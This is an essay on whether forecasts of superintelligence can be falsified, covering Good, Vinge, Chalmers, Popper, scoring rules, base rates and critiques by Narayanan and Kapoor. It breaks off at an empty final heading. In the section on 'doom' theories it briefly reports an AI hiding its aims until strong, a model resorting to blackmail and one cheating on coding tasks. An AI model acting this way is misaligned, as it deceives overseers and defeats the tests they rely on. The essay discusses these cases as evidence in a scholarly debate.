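# Are timelines to superintelligence unfalsifiable? Forecasting a transformative technology without a base rate

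## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be checked

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish forecasts of when it will arrive, which people in the field call timelines. A good timeline is a curve that gives the probability of arrival by each date, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, because a single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is.

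Many published timelines are for an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human. Definitions of AGI vary, and the forecast dates vary with them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". This is less demanding than doing nearly all cognitive work, so AI would meet it sooner.

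Forecasters use "superintelligence" in its older sense, but the word has also picked up an unrelated official meaning. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order that has US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Days earlier, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note on the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term for now has the same legal meaning as the old one, so a federal document about super intelligence may concern any AI system.

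### Good's argument and Vinge's date

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea of a rapid machine takeover to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

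Forty-five years later, the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument in steps, so that a critic can see which one to attack. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines three thresholds. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to support the last premise. A forecaster who accepts this scheme estimates the probability of each step, given the one before it, and multiplies the three. Someone who is 80% sure of each step is therefore only about 51% sure of superintelligence.

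Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, brought the word "singularity" into the subject. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and our models of the future stop working. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas humans can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from us in the same way that we differ from animals. Vinge also gave a range of years, which has not yet ended, writing that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030".

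In the debate over timelines, "singularity" usually means the supposed point at which self-improving technology changes human life beyond what anyone can foresee. Chalmers notes that some people use the word more strictly, in a sense closer to its mathematical one. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, converges to four years, by which point speed would be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit, which leaves room for a very large finite jump.

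### Possible, some day, by a date

People who say that superintelligence is coming may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

They may mean that superintelligence is possible. That is a question about minds and machines, and it doesn't involve dates. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thinking, and John Searle argued that a computer that did might still have no mind. Chalmers replies that the brain is a physical machine, and that if it relies on processes ordinary computers lack, engineers could in principle build something that relies on them too. He sets aside Searle's objection by measuring intelligence purely by what a system does.

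They may mean that superintelligence will come some day. That claim requires a reason to expect that people will build it, as well as evidence that they can. Vinge argued that competition would drive them to do so, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which outlawed the work would only ensure that someone else finished it first. Fisher and Severini call this confident position "strong transformationalism". They contrast it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that current trends will probably continue and that superintelligence is probably feasible, though neither is guaranteed.

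Or they may mean that it will probably come by a stated date. A person can accept every step from Good's machine to the intelligence explosion and still have no view on whether to expect the explosion in 2030 or in 2300. Chalmers defended Good's argument at length, but he wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. In his premises, he took "before long" to mean "within centuries".

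The probability that superintelligence arrives by 2040 can be no higher than the probability that it ever arrives, which can be no higher than the probability that it is possible. An argument that it is possible therefore sets only an upper limit on the probability that it arrives by a given date, and that limit may be of very little help.

### What would count against a forecast

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. "Superintelligence by the end of 2030" is falsifiable because it rules out reaching 2031 without one, whereas "superintelligence some day" rules out nothing that anyone could observe in any particular year. Vinge made both kinds of claim. In a 1995 magazine interview, which Elon University keeps in a database of old predictions, he said only that *if* we ever make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow. That claim sets no date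 for human-level machines, so it can't be shown false just because a given year passes without them.

A forecast can also be checked before its date arrives. Vinge predicted that if the singularity were not on its way, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design. Readers could have checked that prediction twenty years before the deadline for the singularity itself.

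Escape clauses make a forecast harder to refute. Chalmers says that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will to build it, and active prevention. A nuclear war that stopped all computer research would therefore not prove him wrong. He notes that his conclusion would be close to trivial if he counted anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater.

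Checking a forecast also requires written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. Forecasters call these resolution criteria, and they are hard to write for superintelligence. Chalmers' mouse comparison is vivid, but two people could not use it to settle a bet. IEEE's *hyper intelligence*, an engineers' reference page, emphasizes "virtually all" domains, which excludes a program that beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else. Written tests may not solve the problem, since Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any intelligence test in existence. A mind like ours that merely ran far faster would count as a weak form of superhuman intelligence for Vinge, but not for Chalmers, who assumes that extra speed alone adds no intelligence. Vinge's event could also happen without AI in the usual sense, since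 he allowed for superhuman minds made by biology or by close links between people and computers.

### Where a probability comes from

Suppose a builder promises to add a room to a family's house in twelve weeks, and the family wants to know how likely the job is to run more than a month late. They could take the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case, such as the plans, the state of the foundations and the electrician's schedule. Or they could take the outside view, which means looking at how similar jobs turned out. The base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind. If 12 of the last 20 extensions in town ran more than a month late, the base rate is 60%.

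Those 20 extensions are the reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to supply a base rate. Somebody has to choose that class, and the choice can't be made by arithmetic alone. Perhaps only one of this builder's own last five jobs finished late, which would make the base rate 20%. Those jobs are a closer match than the 20 extensions, which include the work of other people's bad builders, but there are only five of them.

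Suppose the family settles on a 60% chance of a late finish from the outside view. This is their prior, the probability they hold before taking specific evidence into account. They can then correct it with evidence from the inside view. They learn that all the materials are already on site, which was true of half the punctual jobs in town and only a quarter of the late ones. Because this evidence is half as likely if the job is going to be late, the odds of a late finish fall from 60 to 40 to 30 to 40, a probability of about 43%.

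A prior of exactly zero would never change, whatever the family learned. Good, who worked in this tradition of statistics, applied the point to religion. According to Gizmodo, he disbelieved in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, so that he could still learn from evidence if any turned up.

There are no earlier cases of superintelligence, so any base rate has to come from other things that someone has judged similar. Forecasters often express the result as a hazard rate, which is the probability that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate can be converted into a timeline. If the rate stays at 3%, the chance that the event has happened within *n* years is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 26% after ten years and 53% after twenty-five.

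### How to grade a probability

If a forecaster says 70% and the event does not happen, was the forecaster wrong? Not exactly, since 70% left room for that. A scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, replaces the yes or no with a number. The most common one bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the forecast as *p*, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap:

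Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 70% forecast scores 0.49 and a 10% forecast scores 0.01. If it does happen, the same forecasts score 0.09 and 0.81. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and reports 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

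A single outcome is still only weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose two people, equally trusted beforehand, give an event a 70% and a 10% chance, and it doesn't happen. The first gave that outcome a 30% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the second by three to one. That is useful but far from conclusive, because even someone with perfect judgement would see three in ten of their 70% forecasts fail.

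A hundred outcomes can test whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 70% on a hundred separate questions, about 70 of the events should occur, and chance alone will rarely push the count below 60 or above 80. If only ten occur, bad luck is not a believable explanation. The forecaster's average Brier score is then 0.45, whereas saying 10% on every question would have scored 0.09.

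The questions do have to be independent, though. A forecaster could publish a probability that superintelligence will arrive by the end of each year from 2027 to 2126, but all hundred forecasts would depend on one event. If it arrived in 2060, the questions about earlier years would resolve "no" and the rest "yes". Forecasts of superintelligence therefore lack the long run of independent results that makes weather forecasters easy to grade.

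As of late 2026, informed people's forecasts for AGI range from before 2030 to around 2050 and beyond. A government or a student choosing a career would plan very differently for an early date than for a late one, and both have to plan before anyone can tell which forecasts were right.

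## The charge that the predictions cannot be proved wrong

According to VoegelinView's *AI and the Dehumanization of Man*, everyone alive will have died "before the bluff can be called", and the singularity will keep receding. Remarks like this mix several objections that have different answers. A critic may object that the prediction has no deadline, that nothing supports it, that nothing observable before the event could count for or against it, or that nobody can foresee discoveries at all.

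The answers also depend on who is making the prediction. Fisher and Severini separate "strong" believers, who hold that AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" believers, who think it likely. They divide sceptics similarly. Weak sceptics are willing to forecast technology over long periods but dispute the rate of growth or the model behind it. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. The charge that timelines are unfalsifiable comes mostly from strong sceptics, and it most weakens the position of strong believers.

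### A prediction without a deadline

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All ravens are black" meets this test because one white raven would refute it. "There is a white raven", with no mention of where or when, can't be refuted, because nobody can search all of space and time to rule one out. "Superintelligence will come eventually" has the same form, since it gives no date.

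A single superintelligent machine would refute the claim that superintelligence will never come, although no finite wait could prove it true. By Popper's criterion, this claim is therefore more scientific than the claim that superintelligence will come someday. That doesn't make it more likely, since Popper meant to distinguish science from other kinds of statement, and he knew that an unfalsifiable statement could be true.

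Some believers have made this prediction without giving a date. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge claimed in 1983 that we could be more certain of the singularity than of the technical processes that would produce it, and he called those processes "not important".

A prediction can be proved wrong if it gives a date, and many believers in the singularity have given one. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello list several in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012). Turing expected machines to match human conversation by 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave 2021 for the singularity in a 1996 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2030. Bringsjord and his colleagues say Turing's prediction fell "completely flat", which means it was falsifiable. Yudkowsky's date has since passed too. The complaint that we will all be dead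 by the deadline is also hard to reconcile with the technology writer Kevin Kelly's complaint that forecasters choose dates they expect to live to see.

Even an undated belief can lose support if the believer says how the probability is spread over the years. Suppose someone thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, superintelligence will never come, and under the second, it has a 3% chance of coming in each year that it has not yet arrived. Twenty-five years without it would be certain under the first hypothesis and have a probability of 0.97²⁵, or about 47%, under the second. After such a wait, the probability that superintelligence will ever come falls from 50% to 32%. Popper's complaint applies in full to a believer who refuses to state either a date or a rate, because this calculation then cannot be done.

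### What a missed date does to a probability

Weak believers attach probabilities to the dates they give. Suppose that A puts the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2040 at 70% and B puts it at 10%. If 2040 passes without it, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 3 (0.9/0.3). If it arrives by then, they shift towards A by a factor of 7 (0.7/0.1).

Two readers can respond correctly to this evidence and still disagree, because how much each should trust A afterwards depends on how much they trusted it before. A reader who started out undecided between A and B would be 75% confident in B if 2040 passed without superintelligence. A reader who had trusted A four times as much as B would still lean slightly towards A, at odds of four to three.

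A probability forecast is never refuted outright, but it can lose support. To deal with this, Popper suggested that scientists adopt a rule of treating extremely improbable results as if the theory forbade them. The rule works for a coin tossed ten thousand times, but it doesn't help with a single event that a forecaster always thought had a 30% chance of not happening.

There is one exception. Someone who says that superintelligence is certain to come by 2040 has left no chance that it won't, so the claim is false if it doesn't. Strong believers are therefore the easiest people to refute if they name a date, and the hardest if they don't.

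### Belief without support

Bringsjord and colleagues object that believers have no grounds for their beliefs. They call this fideism, a term from the philosophy of religion for believing something with little or no evidence. They don't accuse anyone of avoiding dates.

They begin with a class of events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time. Their main example is the miracles of Christianity, because philosophers have argued for centuries about what would justify believing in them. They then examine the belief that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. They place this event, the singularity, in the same class, though they don't call it supernatural, because news that it was coming would change how rational people live, the machines don't exist yet, and it isn't about to happen.

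They allow two respectable bases for such a belief. A rationalist has a logically valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. An empiricist has perceived the thing directly, or reasoned validly from what people have perceived. They call everyone else a fideist. They grade premises on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Its midpoint is "counterbalanced", where a rational person wouldn't bet either way, and the levels above it are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain".

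They test Good's argument in Chalmers' three-step form. They accept that the conclusion follows from the premises but challenge the premises themselves, working down Chisholm's scale.

The first premise, that there will be AI, isn't certain, because one can deny it without contradiction. Suppose that human minds process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, as some mathematical models of infinitely long computations do, and that engineers build AI only from ordinary computers. AI would then never reach the human level. They argue that since nobody has ruled this out, the premise isn't beyond reasonable doubt either. Nor is it evident, because people would have to perceive that it was true, and what they could perceive in 2012 suggested the opposite. They wrote that a sharp toddler made "a mockery" of any machine built to converse. No machine could reliably turn a mathematical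 description of a function into a working program, even for functions that teachers set in introductory courses.

That leaves "probable". They concede that AI's slow progress up to 2012 "isn't much of an argument" against it, but argue that anyone who thinks machines of greater than human intelligence are probable ought to know what the difference in intelligence would consist in. Greater speed would not be enough, they say, and Chalmers agrees. They asked which functions such a machine could compute that a human being can't, and found no answer in the literature. Believers are therefore fideists, they conclude, although the belief may still turn out to be true. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an earlier abstract of the argument, Bringsjord and Bringsjord were harsher, allowing the belief only the standing of a religious view "of the lowest order".

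Much of this counts only against people who claim to be sure. Vinge replied in the same volume that pure deduction isn't much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for future technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. A weak believer doesn't need premises that are certain, or even beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence of perception has also changed since 2012. Language models now converse fluently and write programs well beyond the level of an introductory course, so the two observations Bringsjord and his co-authors used against the first premise now support it.

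They also ask for too much when they demand to know what the difference consists in. Some people are far better mathematicians than others, yet nobody has shown that the best of them compute functions that the rest couldn't compute with enough time and paper. By the same standard, nobody could say that one person is more intelligent than another. The demand is more reasonable as a request for resolution criteria.

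In one respect their test is too lenient, because three premises can each be probable while the conclusion is not. If each step has a 60% chance, given the one before it, the chance of superintelligence is only about 22%. A forecaster who multiplies these chances and reports 22% isn't a believer in their sense and hasn't taken anything on faith.

Diane Proudfoot, another philosopher in the volume, examines people she calls techno-supernaturalists, who expect technology to make us immortal as software. She sees faith in how they handle problems with their views. Kurzweil, for example, holds that a person is a pattern that could live on in another medium. He concedes that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him, but he keeps the theory. Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's account of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding. She also objects that the promise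 of a bliss no human can imagine has very little content.

She suggests that such hopes may ease the fear of death, but grants in a footnote that this doesn't falsify the singularity hypothesis. Her argument against software immortality also has no bearing on when machines will outperform people, so Kurzweil's date of 2030 will prove right or wrong whether or not he is right about copying.

A forecaster's probability could still rest on other people's faith. Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys over-represented people who already accepted those arguments. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and the response rate in the later survey was 31%. This is a fair objection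 to the source of the estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong, and a forecaster who adopts an inflated probability will get a worse score.

### Theories that predict nothing before the end

A forecast can have a date, a probability and some evidence behind it, and still give nobody anything to check for decades. The best-known versions of this complaint are about predictions that superintelligence will kill or disempower everyone, not about when it will arrive, and only part of the complaint applies to timelines.

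Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons for permitting suffering that we cannot detect, so our failure to find any is not evidence that there are none. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, argues that Bostrom reasons in a similar way when he defends the claim that superintelligence is a risk. Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while weak, because good behaviour kept it running, and then turn on people once strong. If so, good behaviour in tests doesn't show that the AI is safe.

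Critics of sceptical theism say it undermines our ordinary beliefs and practices, because if hidden reasons can lie behind anything we see, we can no longer trust appearances. Danaher thinks AI doomsaying could have similar effects. That could be a reason to reject the doomsayers' position or, paradoxically, a further reason to join them. He concludes that people in the debate need to reconsider how much weight a mere possibility deserves.

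Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge more bluntly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that current training methods produce AIs with alien preferences and that such AIs would kill everyone once they became powerful enough. Barnett and his co-authors ask for testable predictions about earlier systems, not for proof in the form of an unfriendly superintelligence, and say that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

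Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these are human vices, not alien ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also discount friendly behaviour because companies train models to show it. Barnett and his co-authors compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to work is plotting to poison the office.

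The critics' charge that the theory cannot be proved wrong conflicts with their own claim that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely, if ever, catch AIs doing. If that claim is right, the theory does make a prediction about today's systems, and the evidence counts against it. Their complaint about how Yudkowsky and Soares responded to events is stronger. They say that the two foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get these models to behave well, and afterwards maintained that their theories had been compatible with both developments all along.

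When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied to Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk have to rest on logic, because there are good reasons to think that dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to accept that observing today's systems can't reassure anyone, which is what troubled Danaher.

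Others who share the pessimists' worries reply that falsifiability is a relation between two rival theories. If optimists and pessimists both expect chatbots to be helpful until very late in AI development, helpful chatbots test neither view, and optimists can't fairly call only the pessimists' view unfalsifiable. This stretches Popper's term, which applies to a theory on its own. That is why "never" is falsifiable and "eventually" is not. But the reply is right about evidence, because an observation favours one theory over another only if the first made it more likely.

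The same holds for A and B, who disagree about 2040. If they both think it 90% likely that AI will reach some agreed milestone by 2030, reaching it leaves the odds between them unchanged. If A had instead given the milestone 80% and B 40%, reaching it would double the odds in A's favour, while missing it would shift them towards B by a factor of 3 (0.6/0.2). That is as large a shift as 2040 arriving without superintelligence would produce on its own, and it would come ten years sooner.

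This is the part of the demand that applies to predictions of dates as well as predictions of doom. It applies to weak believers as much as to strong ones, because putting a probability on 2040 doesn't by itself provide an earlier test. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in 2060 can say where to point a telescope in 2050. Similarly, anyone who derives a date from a theory of how AI advances should be able to say what the theory implies for the years in between, as Vinge did with hardware performance.

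An outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can predict in which minute. But physicists know this from observing enormous numbers of similar atoms, and forecasters have no past cases of superintelligence to learn from.

The pessimists expect no early evidence because an AI might hide its aims. That reason applies less well to timelines, since companies usually want customers to see what their systems can do. Only a forecaster who expects a sudden leap from unimpressive machines has a comparable reason to expect no warning, and even that forecast can be checked once its date arrives.

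### Whether anyone can foresee a discovery

Popper had a more ambitious argument, which would seem to rule out dated forecasts as well, with or without probabilities. He set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against thinkers who claimed to have found the laws of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, since anyone who knew today what we shall discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. Superintelligence seems a clear example, because it presumably depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

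Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks has charged Kurzweil with unscientific historicism of this sort. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" runs from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through brains and tools, to a singularity in the mid-2040s that he calls our "destiny". The American historian Henry Adams had tried something similar a century earlier. He generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of acceleration, and in 1909 he wrongly predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

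Popper distinguished laws, which hold without exception, from trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them. He warned that a trend of many centuries can change within a decade. Strong believers who treat a curve as inevitable have mistaken a trend for a law, and sceptics can do the same with a different curve. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, thinks that growth under competition follows an S-curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising, though Modis had said that his prediction was only notional.

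The argument concerns the content of future knowledge, so it has much less force against someone who says "70% by 2040". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated it with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. To explain what he means, he has to describe a wheel, and by describing it he invents it. But without having a wheel in mind, he could have predicted that somebody would soon find an easier way to move heavy loads. Forecasters define superintelligence by what it could do, so they can predict its arrival without knowing how it would work. Chipmakers did much the same for decades when they forecast how many transistors would fit on a chip before anyone had worked out how to fit them.

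Popper said that his argument didn't rule out every kind of social prediction, and he accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. Bostrom's weaker claim is close to this kind of prediction, because it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Vinge's view of life after the singularity is consistent with Popper's argument, because Vinge defined the singularity as the point at which our models stop working.

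Still, the date of a discovery depends partly on what the discovery is. A builder who knows every remaining step can add up how long the steps will take. Nobody can do that for superintelligence without knowing which discoveries are missing. This is the best reason for the caution of strong sceptics such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. A forecaster who wants to look further has to base the probability on something else, such as how long comparable efforts took or how quickly AI is improving on measurable tasks.

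## The charge that there is no base rate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how anyone could justify a probability for an event with no precedent. They criticize estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which people worried about AI often quote to governments. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately.

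Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, nobody would take the figure seriously without seeing their evidence. Yet people accept figures about AI, they say, because a number looks like the product of a method. A tipster can quote odds on the Kentucky Derby without giving reasons, since nobody has to bet. But a government that acts on a forecast imposes burdens on other people, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials therefore have to explain the forecast to the public, so they need the forecaster to explain it to them.

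They know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic. A forecaster can point to past cases, derive an estimate from a reasonably well-trusted theory, or rely on a good record of earlier forecasts. They argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

### Past cases and theories

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is good enough for setting a premium. Coin tosses are easier to predict than car accidents, and international politics is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, so AI differs from car accidents only in degree, but they think the difference is enormous. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference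 classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these helps predict whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and he is uncertain only about which bust contains it.

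Narayanan and Kapoor think that asteroid impacts are the one threat to humanity that allows something similar. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy and extrapolate to larger impacts. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system.

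Progress in AI depends on inventions and on how people govern them, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by estimating how much the human brain does and assuming that AGI would need about the same. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions "far more tenuous" than the ones about asteroids.

Without past cases or a theory, a forecast is a personal judgement, and people's judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, typical high and low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of at least 100.

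### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's good record on questions such as elections is a reason to trust their forecast of extinction. They make the point with another story about aliens. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start expecting them, because skill at predicting elections may not extend to aliens.

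They add a mathematical difficulty with very small probabilities, which would remain even if the skill carried over. They work it out for two scoring rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, if the event happens, and ln 0.3, or −1.20, if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

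Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so even an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%. F is the better forecaster by construction. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that, under the logarithmic score, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of having the better average score.

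The number is so large because G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Averaged over all events, F's expected lead is about 0.000025 per forecast, while each forecaster's score varies by about 0.3 from one event to the next. The effect of luck on an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it falls from 0.03 after a hundred forecasts to 0.00003 after a hundred million, about the size of F's lead. Under the Brier score, the number rises to about a trillion, because squaring such small errors makes F's lead even smaller.

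A forecaster could therefore overstate remote risks by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent average score. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that such an error is "simply empirically undetectable". Much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events. If they predicted the same ones, they would get identical scores on 99 events in every hundred, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough to detect the error.

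An examiner could also ignore average scores and look only at the events to which G gave 1%. If the true risks were around one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 such events would happen. If the true risks were 1%, the chance that none happened would be only about one in twenty.

This check would be informative about extinction, though, only if the 300 events resembled it and we knew how they turned out. Nobody has such a set of events, so the argument that a record can't justify a probability of extinction depends on the lack of a reference class.

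### From extinction to arrival dates

The complaint about past cases applies to timelines as well as extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the usual reference classes are no help in predicting whether people will develop superintelligence, and the brain comparisons they criticize are models for predicting when AGI will arrive.

The argument about very small probabilities mostly doesn't apply here, because most timeline forecasts are nowhere near zero. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky estimated the chance of AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 50% chance that AGI, once it exists, will take less than ten years to spread through society.

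Errors in this range show up quickly. Suppose one forecaster says 50% on a series of separate questions and another correctly says 20%. After twenty-five questions, the second has about a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. This comparison doesn't require a hundred million questions, but someone would still have to show that skill on those questions carries over to superintelligence.

Small probabilities matter at the near end of a timeline. If one forecaster gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving by the end of next year and another gives it a 0.01% chance, we can't tell which of them to believe from their average scores on everyday questions.

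Narayanan and Kapoor are also more willing to trust a forecaster's track record for forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on a test or effects on the economy. They no longer consider these events unique or rare, and they accept that someone who has predicted several milestones well will probably predict later ones well. They worry about what the milestones mean. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the fine print defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

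Superintelligence is much less like anything people have observed than an exam result is. But forecasters can test their skill on some of the steps towards superintelligence, which they can't do with extinction.

How much justification a timeline needs also depends on what people do with it. A student choosing a career has nobody else to convince. A government that wants to train more people to test AI systems has to convince taxpayers, but it needs a weaker case than one that wants to stop companies from building those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts matter less to the legitimacy of low-stakes measures.

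### One event, several classes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, thinks that even events that look unique belong to reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him on "Grexit", Greece's possible departure from the euro. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Grexit would have been a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion, all of which had happened before.

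The doubt is much older than AI forecasting. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who questioned whether unique events can have probabilities. The usual reply is that every event is unique in some way. Even a coin toss differs from every earlier toss, and we treat it as one of a series only because we think the differences don't matter.

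Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) asks whether anyone really believes that nuclear war was no more likely during the Cuban Missile Crisis than just afterwards, once Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline. The post credits Tetlock with the point that we can test whether one-off events have probabilities. If such numbers meant nothing, people who assigned them to hundreds of different political events would do no better than people who picked numbers at random. Some forecasters do much better, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that Tetlock's methods have worked in geopolitics.

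But belonging to several classes doesn't give an event a base rate. A forecaster would still have to decide how much weight to give each class before saying anything about Greece, just as the family had to choose between the whole town's extensions and their own builder's jobs. Forecasters can learn from hundreds of political events which sorts of class tend to predict well, but they have no results for superintelligence, so reasonable people can go on choosing different classes and getting different answers.

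### What a number adds

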